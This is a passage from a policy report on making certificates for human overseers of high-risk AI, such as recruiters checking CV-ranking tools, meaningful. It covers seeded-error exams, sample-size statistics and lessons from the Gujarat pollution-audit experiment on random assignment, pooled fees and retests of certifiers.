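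Experts can build the cases by removing the names from real outputs and planting the kinds of error that the software makes. At least two other experts should then judge each case without knowing where the errors are. The scheme owner could keep some of the cases on which they disagree and report those results separately, because dropping every disputed case would remove most questions of fairness and leave mainly misread dates.

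The pilot needs people of different ability, such as experienced recruiters and office staff who have never hired anyone. A case that everyone gets right does little to distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones. If the experienced recruiters do worse on a case than the beginners, the marking key is probably wrong. The scheme owner should also check whether candidates can spot the planted cases from unintended clues, such as invented CVs being shorter than real ones.

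### How many errors the exam needs

Suppose the recruiter catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, or 80%. For an observed rate *p* and *n* errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, the margin is 0.175, or about 18 percentage points. A more exact method puts her true rate between 58% and 92%. For a margin of 10 points, the exam needs about 62 errors (1.96² × 0.16 / 0.1²).

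Waiting for 62 natural errors would take far too long. If the ranking tool is wrong in 2% of cases, the recruiter would have to review about 3,100 cases to see that many, which would take 103 hours at two minutes a case. Someone else would first have to work out which 62 cases were wrong. If the scheme owner seeds errors in a fifth of the cases, the recruiter needs to review only 310, which takes about ten hours and could be spread over several days. The 248 correct outputs among them are enough to measure a false alarm rate of 10% to within about four points. Seeding errors in half the cases would cut the time to four hours, but candidates would learn to expect errors far more often than they occur at work.

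A short exam is also unreliable near the pass mark. If the recruiter's true detection rate is 80% and she needs 16 out of 20, she has a 63% chance of passing. If she took two equally difficult versions, she would pass one and fail the other 47% of the time. The scheme owner can raise the pass mark to keep weaker candidates out, but a short exam would then fail many strong ones too.

| | 20 seeded errors | 62 seeded errors |
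|---|---|---|
| Margin around an observed 80% | 18 points | 10 points |
| Lowest pass mark at which someone who catches 70% passes less than 5% of the time | 18 (90%) | 50 (81%) |
| Chance that someone who catches 90% reaches that mark | 68% | 99% |

These figures assume that the errors are equally difficult and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. Real exams would be somewhat less precise. A scheme owner that wants to evaluate a course rather than each person on it can use shorter exams because it can pool the results. If 50 recruiters are each tested on 20 errors, they make 1,000 decisions in total, which gives a margin of error of 2.5 points at best for the group's average.

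### From the exam to the job

In the fifth step, which sellers have most often skipped, the scheme owner would test a group of working recruiters, withhold the scores from their managers, and plant errors in their normal workload over the following months. The errors could involve invented applicants, such as a strong candidate ranked 140th, so that no real person loses a job because of the study. The recruiters and their representatives should know that errors are being planted, but not in which cases.

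The scheme owner then compares exam scores with detection at work. With 30 recruiters, a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.66, so the exam might be nearly useless or very good. With 100 recruiters, the interval narrows to between 0.22 and 0.55. The study also has to include people who fail the exam. If employers assign only those who pass, the scores will lie close together and the exam will look less predictive than it is.

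When the scheme owner sets the pass mark, it should state how much worse it considers a missed error than a false alarm. It should ask both applicants and employers whether they accept that ratio, and set the mark before it sees how many paying candidates would fail.

An employer could compare two certificates if their owners published the same information about each test: the number of seeded errors, the average detection and false alarm rates, the pass rate, the retake rule and the correlation with performance at work. Publishing this would not reveal any test questions. The owners could also release cases they no longer use, so that outside researchers can judge how hard they were.

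When the provider updates the ranking tool, the scheme owner can run the exam's original CVs through the new version. Exam cases based on errors the software no longer makes are out of date, and certified recruiters need a short retest on any new errors. The ISO/IEC 17024 draft allows the recertification interval to be based on technological change and the risks from an incompetent person, so a scheme for fast-changing software could justify a certificate that lasts months instead of years.

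### A shared bank of secret cases

Few certifiers could afford to do all this alone, and a certifier that writes its own cases can always make them easier. Both problems would shrink if certifiers drew their cases from a shared bank that someone else controlled. New York's emissions tests offer some support for this, because competition barely raised pass rates where the rules left mechanics less room to cheat.

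The owner of the case bank should not sell courses or earn more when people pass. A group of certifiers could set up the bank quickly, but its members would decide together how hard their own exams should be. A public authority for the sector has less reason to be lenient and may find it easier to get data from providers. The Commission's Joint Research Centre, which can help the AI Office review draft standards, is another candidate, though it would need staff who know recruitment, credit and medicine. Whoever owns the bank would send the certifier a fresh selection of cases shortly before each exam, and the certifier would return the answers for marking.

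### Comparing certifiers on the same candidates

A shared bank still leaves certifiers free to supervise exams carelessly or to interpret vague answers generously. Laboratories have a method for exposing such differences, called proficiency testing. An organiser sends portions of one sample, such as water containing a known amount of lead, to many laboratories. It converts each laboratory's result *x* into a score:

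*z* = (*x* − *X*) / σ

Here *X* is the reference value and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score beyond 2 in either direction is usually a warning, and one beyond 3 calls for action.

If the same recruiter sat ten certifiers' exams, she would learn something from each, which could affect her later results. An organiser could instead send every certifier the same recorded exam sessions and ask for a verdict on each. This would compare how strictly the certifiers mark, but not how they run their exams.

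A fuller comparison would use volunteers whose detection rates the organiser has already measured on the case bank. The organiser would randomly assign them to certifiers, where they would take the exam as ordinary customers. Suppose their measured rates imply that 40% should pass, and the acceptable spread is 8 points. A certifier that passes 64% of its group has a *z* of 3, because its pass rate is 24 points above the expected rate, or three times the spread. The expected rate has to come from the volunteers' measured detection rates rather than the certifiers' average, which would be too lenient if certifiers had competed by making their exams easier.

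Small groups of volunteers would reveal only large differences between certifiers. If two certifiers each examine 40 volunteers who catch 60% of errors, one with a pass mark of 16 out of 20 should pass about two, while one with a pass mark of 12 should pass about 24, a difference too large to mistake for chance. To distinguish pass marks of 15 and 14 reliably, the organiser would need about 150 such volunteers at each certifier. Proficiency testing could therefore catch the worst certifiers early but would be slow to detect a gradual decline.

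### Cost, leaks and differences between jobs

Cost is the most serious objection. If experts needed three hours at €80 an hour to write and check each seeded error, 1,000 errors would cost €240,000, not counting the correct cases or the exams. That is €24 each if spread over 10,000 recruiters, which is less than the cheapest courses, but €480 each for 500 people who oversee a rare medical device. Shared exams therefore make most sense for common jobs. For rare ones, a hospital might do better to plant errors in its own workflow and publish the method.

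Candidates will also leak questions. If each exam draws 62 errors at random from a bank of 1,000, ten candidates who pool their memories could reconstruct up to 47% of the bank. A bank of 5,000 would reduce that to 12% but cost five times as much. The ISO/IEC 17024 draft requires certifiers to consider the threat from reusing exam material, to have candidates sign confidentiality agreements and to monitor results for signs of cheating. A scheme owner can monitor results by mixing new cases with old ones. If candidates keep improving on the old cases but not on the new, the old ones have probably leaked.

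Trainers will teach whatever the exam contains. This does little harm if the cases resemble the work, because a recruiter who has learned to look for career gaps has learned something useful. It becomes a problem when trainers know every type of error in the exam and candidates stop looking for anything else. The scheme owner could publish a practice set that omits some types of error, then report whether candidates do much worse on those in the exam.

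Oversight jobs also differ too much for a single exam. *How to Test for Compliance* contrasts autonomous vehicles, where an overseer may have to stay alert for long periods, with hiring and credit scoring, where the overseer may need training in moral reasoning. A general standard could still set the method, the minimum number of errors and the figures to publish, and let each sector choose the cases. Standard-setters might borrow the three groups in the European draft, since someone who reviews rankings afterwards needs a different exam from someone who responds to alerts or watches a system continuously.

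### Measure first or certify now

In an August 2026 brief, Velasco and colleagues advise against an AI literacy certificate for now because, they argue, it would make untested courses look rigorous. They want governments to work with industry, training providers and researchers to commission a validated measure first, rather than leave it to the market. In the meantime, an agreed method for testing whether training works would let buyers compare sellers without a certificate.

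Their own call for documented assessments of overseers makes it hard to wait for a validated instrument. An employer that follows the call has to assess the recruiter now, and no validated instrument exists. Training providers would also help build the measure, though they have an interest in how their own courses score.

The case for certifying now also starts from the fact that employers are already buying. The introduction to the ISO/IEC 17024 draft presents certification as a response to fast technological change, because it can compensate for differences in people's education and training. An accredited scheme would at least bring documented exams and controls on conflicts of interest, which a €49 course may lack. It would also produce the candidate data that certifiers need when they reconfirm the validity and reliability of their exams, as they must do at intervals.

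Britain's free AI Skills Hub offers short courses developed by industry and assessed against a government benchmark. People who finish them earn a government-backed digital badge. The scheme shows that a government can issue a recognised credential quickly and on a large scale, but not that badge holders are more competent.

The argument for measuring first is stronger for overseers of high-risk systems, because a wrong certificate does more harm there than in a general course on chatbots. Once thousands of recruiters hold a certificate, their employers and the certifier will resist a harder exam that many of the recruiters would fail. But the argument for starting early to gather data is also sound, and a scheme owner could act on it without certifying anyone. It could run the exam and report each person's detection rate, false alarm rate and margin of error, with no pass mark until the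 comparison with real work is complete. Employers could use the scores straight away to see which recruiters need help, although those that wanted a certificate for their files would be disappointed.

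## What regulators could change about payment, selection and checks

A certifier with a validated exam can still mark it leniently if employers choose and pay the certifier. The Indian state of Gujarat had the same problem with the private auditors who measured factory pollution. Researchers and the state regulator changed who chose and paid the auditors, and measured the effects.

### The Gujarat experiment

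In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The court also required audit teams to have relevant degrees and get a new certificate every two years, barred audit firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify an auditor for a false report. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

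Audit prices alone suggested that something was wrong. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report on the experiment, adds that some auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

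The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. They had independent engineering colleges repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
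4. In the second year they tied the fee to accuracy, paying 35,000 rupees to the least accurate quarter of auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 52,500 to the most accurate half.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 6% |
| Dust readings that auditors reported as just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit when the colleges measured again | 19% | 14% |

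False reports of compliance fell by 80% under the new system. Some bias remained, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges found. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for dust when 59% did, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that Duflo directs.

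In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully about plants they were assigned than about plants that hired them, so a lack of skill can't explain the false reports.

Pollution from plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. A parallel experiment raised the number of government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. The researchers thought the inspections were still several steps away from a penalty. Diakopoulos (2026) similarly argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit only produces information, which others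 have to act on.

The main limit of the Gujarat experiment is that it tested the changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no repeat measurements could still take bribes. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat measurements. Randomly assigning auditors to plants would do little if the fee did not cover the work. The researchers also have some evidence, though not from a randomized comparison, that the accuracy bonus had a separate benefit. A regulator that copied only the cheapest measure could not count on the 80% reduction.

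Oversight certificates are also harder to check than pollution audits. The engineering colleges could put an instrument in the same chimney, but nobody can measure a recruiter's skill so directly. The researchers also raised the money for the pool themselves, and a permanent scheme could not rely on that. Gujarat was evidently persuaded, since it later introduced its own reforms, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

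### Assigning certifiers and pooling their fees

If a public office assigned certifiers, the recruiter's employer would tell the office which job, software and language the exam had to cover. The office would then pick a certifier at random from those qualified, excluding any that had advised the employer, so a reputation for leniency would not bring a certifier more clients.

A reputation for good exams would not bring a certifier clients either. The office could correct this by giving more clients to certifiers whose results held up when checked. It could also offer the employer a choice of three certifiers drawn at random. That would preserve some competition, though the employer could still pick the most lenient of the three. If the scheme had ten certifiers, the most lenient of them all would appear in only 30% of draws.

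Gujarat's plants had to have an audit, but no law requires the recruiter's employer to buy a certificate, so an employer that disliked its assigned certifier could switch to a €49 course. Making certification compulsory would solve this, but it would be premature while no exam has been validated. A scheme owner could instead require by contract that anyone who wants its certificate accept the certifier drawn for them. Employers would agree only if they valued this certificate above others, for example because an insurer or a regulator gave it more weight. Governments could be the first to use such a scheme, for their own overseers.

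A simpler option is for each employer to pay a set amount per overseer into a pool, which would pay the certifier the same for a pass or a fail. Similarly, a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required borrowers to pay credit rating agencies up front. Retakes should go to a different certifier, so the first gains nothing by failing people.

The fee has to cover the work. Gujarat's flat fee was almost twice what plants had been paying, and an oversight exam with enough seeded errors would also cost more than a quiz. If 10,000 recruiters a year take a €200 exam and independent examiners retest a fifth of them at €150 each, the retests cost €300,000 and raise the price to €230 per recruiter. The increase is modest, but someone has to set the price, and certifiers will argue for a higher one than employers will.

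### Retesting certificate holders

The closest equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements is to retest some of the people who have just passed. An independent examiner could retest them on new cases from a shared bank within a few weeks, so that forgetting and software updates don't distort the result.

A small sample would be enough to expose a very lenient certifier. For example, an examiner could retest 20 certificate holders from each of the two certifiers with pass marks of 16 and 12 out of 20, using 62 seeded errors and a pass mark of 50. Half of each certifier's candidates are recruiters who catch 60% of errors, and the other half are recruiters who catch 90%.

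| | Pass mark of 16 | Pass mark of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who pass the original exam | 50% | 80% |
| Certificate holders who fail the retest | 6% | 38% |
| Expected failures among 20 people retested | 1 | 7 or 8 |

If the regulator investigated every certifier with four or more failures, it would wrongly investigate the strict certifier about 3% of the time and miss the lenient one about as often. A certifier with a pass mark of 15 would be much harder to detect.

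A failed retest should count against the certifier, not the recruiter. If she could lose her job by failing, she would have good reason to refuse the retest, and her employer would have good reason to coach her. The regulator also can't rely on retests alone, because the recruiter will be more careful than usual when she knows she is being tested. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, and the researchers recognised that plants could run their pollution controls harder on the day of a visit. Planting errors in her normal work would reveal more, but the regulator would need her employer's cooperation.

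Regulators could also publish each certifier's pass rate alongside its retest failures. Publishing pass rates alone might make matters worse, because an employer that wants its recruiters to pass would choose the certifier with the 80% pass rate. With the retest results, a buyer would also see that 38% of that certifier's successful candidates failed a retest soon afterwards. Some employers would still prefer the easier exam, but an insurer, a customer or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the retest results to distinguish between the two certificates.

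The last measure is to withdraw recognition from certifiers that keep passing weak candidates. Gujarat had this power under the old system, and the false reports continued. Withdrawal is also hard to use because it could leave hundreds of employers without valid certificates through no fault of their own. A regulator could more easily stop a certifier from issuing new certificates for three months, or make it pay for retesting everyone it had recently passed. It could keep permanent withdrawal for repeat cases.

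### How many checks deter leniency

Concern for its reputation deters a certifier from leniency only if exposure is likely and costly enough. Regulators can increase both. Suppose leniency towards one client earns a certifier €2,000, and exposure would cost it €100,000 in penalties and lost business. Leniency loses money on average when the chance of exposure exceeds 2,000 / 100,000, or 2%.

Checks will miss some leniency. If a check spots it only half the time, the regulator has to check 4% of cases to produce a 2% chance of exposure. In general, the share of cases to check, *s*, has to satisfy

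*s* > *G* / (*d* × *L*)

where *G* is the gain from one lenient case, *d* is the chance that a check spots the leniency, and *L* is the loss from exposure.

| Loss from exposure | Chance of exposure needed | Cases to check if half of checks spot leniency |
|---|---|---|
| €200,000 | 1% | 2% |
| €100,000 | 2% | 4% |
| €20,000 | 10% | 20% |
| €4,000 | 50% | 100% |

In the lower rows, the seller can close and reopen under another name, so the regulator would have to check a large share of its cases or require a deposit before recognising it. Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the advantage of being honest. If a check wrongly exposes an honest certifier 10% of the time, the 4% in the second row rises to 5%.

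This calculation treats each client separately, but a certifier can decide to be lenient towards all of them. With 100 clients, it would gain €200,000. If the regulator checks 4% of cases and detects half of the leniency in them, the chance of at least one exposure is 87%. But if the certifier loses €100,000 only once, however many cases are exposed, its expected loss is €87,000, which leaves an expected profit of €113,000. The one-off loss would have to exceed about €231,000 to deter it. Penalties should therefore grow with the number of certificates a firm has issued, or the firm should stand to lose its whole business.

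These changes work only if certifiers know about the checks. In Gujarat, the regulator's 20% checking rate was public knowledge, but the visits were unannounced.

### What market surveillance authorities could do

Assigned certifiers and pooled fees would need new rules or a voluntary scheme. But the market surveillance authorities that enforce the AI Act can use existing powers to influence the market through employers once the high-risk duties apply to recruitment on 2 December 2027. The Act extends the EU's general market surveillance powers to deployers, so an authority can demand documents from the recruiter's employer and inspect its premises unannounced. An employer that replies with misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. Anyone who suspects a breach, including a rejected applicant, can complain to the authority.

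The authority could ask the employer how it chose its overseers, how much time they have per applicant, whether they can depart from the ranking without a manager's signature, and how many deliberately planted errors they have caught. If the employer answered with a certificate, the authority could ask for the exam results behind it. The authority has no direct power over a training firm that neither provides nor uses the AI system. But employers who faced these questions would start asking certifiers the same things, and might add a right to the exam data to their contracts.

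Some checks on oversight don't require an exam. The provider's instructions must state how accurate the ranking tool is. Suppose they imply that 2% of its decisions are wrong, and the employer's logs show that the recruiter changed 3 of 5,000 decisions in six months. At that error rate, about 100 were probably wrong, so the authority has a reason to investigate further. This doesn't prove poor oversight, since the tool may be more accurate with this employer's applicants than in the provider's tests.

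An oversight certificate creates no presumption of compliance, so the authority can also give it no weight. An employer that relies on a quiz has to persuade the authority that the quiz shows competence. Under the Act, an authority setting a fine must consider the measures the company took, and it can then also judge whether a certificate was a serious measure or a formality. The European Commission could make this consistent across countries in its forthcoming guidelines on Article 26, for instance by saying that a certificate counts for little unless the certifier publishes detection and false alarm rates.

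If authorities published a list of acceptable certificates, employers would probably treat certification as compulsory, and sellers would lobby to get on the list. The guidance should say that a small firm that tests its own recruiters with planted errors and keeps honest records may have better evidence of oversight than one that buys a certificate.

### Action against false claims

Regulators can also act against misleading advertising by the sellers. The closest model is a US case against accessiBe, which sold software to make websites accessible to people with disabilities. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that accessiBe had falsely claimed its AI tool could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard. It also alleged that the company had presented reviews as independent when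 the reviewers were connected with it. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million and to stop making such claims about its automated products without evidence to support them.

The accessiBe case resembles the market for oversight certificates in several ways. The buyers were mostly businesses that wanted to show they complied with the rules, and those without technical knowledge could hardly test the product. If it failed, the harm fell mainly on people with disabilities, who had not bought it. The FTC compared what the company promised with what it could prove, which did not require writing a standard for accessibility software. If a seller claims that its certificate proves a recruiter can oversee AI, an authority could likewise ask for the evidence.

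EU law covers less when the buyer is a business. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on misleading sellers, protects consumers. It bans displaying a quality mark without authorisation and falsely claiming approval by a public or private body. In some cross-border cases, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover. An employer that buys 50 exams is not a consumer. A recruiter who pays for her own exam might be one, but a seller could argue that she bought it for her profession.

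Business buyers rely on the older Directive on misleading and comparative advertising, which leaves much of the enforcement to national law. It lets courts or authorities require an advertiser to prove its factual claims, but it sets no EU-wide level of fines. In many countries, enforcement depends on a competitor or trade association going to court. A strict certifier has a reason to sue a lenient one that advertises falsely, but it may not have the money.

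Neither approach helps against a weak certificate that its seller describes accurately. A seller that offers "a one-hour introduction with a quiz" makes no false promise, even if an employer later shows the certificate to a court as proof of competence. Authorities can address this problem only by looking at how employers use the certificate.

### Licensed verifiers in the United States

Some US states are trying to regulate the assessors themselves. Their laws mainly concern companies that build the most advanced AI models, not people such as recruiters who use AI at work, but the lawmakers face the same questions about independence. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the measures, some of which the campaign group helped lawmakers to develop:

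| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Virginia (HB 797) | Tells a legislative commission to study a licence for independent AI auditors and recommend a law |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access and publication |
| California (SB 813) | Asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers |
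| California (AB 1405) | Creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering audits |

California could remove a bad auditor from its register, whereas most sellers of oversight courses currently have no such status to lose. But a register mainly shows who is in the market. The Transparency Coalition mentions no random assignment or central fee pool in any of the three states. It expects reputation to keep auditors honest and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron. That example only partly supports the argument, because Arthur Andersen approved the books despite having one of the best reputations in accounting.

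It also matters whether states license auditors before they make audits compulsory. Illinois required audits before it had a supply of recognised auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) introduces a column saying that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". Virginia is studying a licence for auditors first. An oversight scheme would do better to follow Virginia, because employers forced to buy certificates at short notice would take whatever was available.

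### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord sets out four layers of control for advanced models (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord also names no auditors, according to *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026).

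Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies later agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The standards will cover the companies' controls, so they won't settle who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. The companies will also hire their auditors at least a month before the standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

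Two prominent critics have pointed to missing rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and undergo independent quality review. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

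Desai runs Schellman, which provides the accredited AI assurance she recommends, as her article discloses. A-LIGN also sells accredited audits. Requiring accreditation would bring both firms business and keep some cheaper rivals out. Their criticism is still right, because the accord doesn't define independence, which anyone can check by reading it. Their commercial interest matters more when they propose a remedy. Neither firm would obviously gain from random assignment or a fixed fee, and Desai's list of reforms includes neither.

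Desai also welcomes a joint product from the AICPA and AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. That schedule would suit oversight certificates too, but the client would still choose and pay the assessor.

The accord's board committee is a more useful model for employers. If the recruiter's certifier reported to a committee of the employer's board, or to both the committee and workers' representatives, a manager who wanted good results could not quietly discard a bad report. The employer would still influence who gets the contract next year.

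### The UK's roadmap

The British government has taken a slower route. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, covers firms that independently assess AI systems. It proposes to bring together professional bodies and other experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, and to identify what information assessors need from the companies they assess. Professional certification or registration could follow. The roadmap also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

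This sequence makes sense for oversight certificates, because the first problem to solve is the lack of a valid measure. A code of ethics would help honest assessors refuse improper requests. But it is voluntary, and Gujarat's experience suggests that qualifications and professional rules do little while the customer chooses and pays the assessor. The British plan is more likely to improve assessors' skills than to change their incentives.

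### Too few people to do the checking

Understaffing is a serious problem for any plan that relies on regulators. The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because national authorities were not ready, and an authority that can't inspect many employers won't want to run an exam system as well.

Checking certifiers takes far fewer people than checking employers. If a country had 30 certifiers and the authority retested 20 people certified by each every year, it would run 600 retests annually. At ten hours per exam, with one supervisor for every ten candidates, supervision would take 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year. Writing cases and investigating suspicious results would add a good deal more work. The authority could hire universities to run the retests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with engineering colleges, which never competed for the audits they checked.

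Assessors are scarce too. In Krywko's article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo says that a team auditing an AI company needs an expert for every role on the development team. An examiner of recruiters needs different and more common expertise, because many experienced recruiters could learn to judge rankings. Assessors would be harder to find for rare medical devices or small language groups. With only two certifiers, random assignment would do little, and suspending one would give the other a monopoly. By contrast, the Gujarat experiment had between 34 and 42 audit firms working each year.

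Adding more examiners won't help without a valid exam. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

### Small firms and capture

Stricter rules could shut out small firms. Desai warns that if assurance becomes too expensive for small developers, it will leave gaps in the market. A pool could charge a flat price per overseer, so on the figures above an employer with two recruiters would pay €460, while one with 500 would pay €115,000 and cover most of the fixed costs. Retests would burden small certifiers more than large ones, because twenty retests equal half the annual output of a firm that certifies 40 people a year, but only 1% for one that certifies 2,000. The regulator could spread a small certifier's retests over several years,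 though it would then take longer to notice a decline.

Capture means that an assessor or regulator comes to serve the people it is supposed to check. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, tells Krywko that placing auditors inside AI companies is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because they would work and socialise with the staff. Random assignment limits this by moving certifiers between employers. But certifiers would then have an incentive to lobby the office that assigns clients and sets fees instead. The office could also come to depend on certifiers, because its scheme would fail without enough of them. It could reduce the risk of capture by publishing how it draws certifiers and how many of each certifier's candidates fail the retest, and by using several universities for the retests.

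The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that poorly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This could happen even with a well-run scheme if lawmakers rewarded employers for joining by making its certificate a complete defence. The recruiter might pass an honest exam in March and then miss the candidate in 140th place in June because her manager had doubled her workload. The candidate's lawyer should still be able to ask about the June review, despite the certificate.
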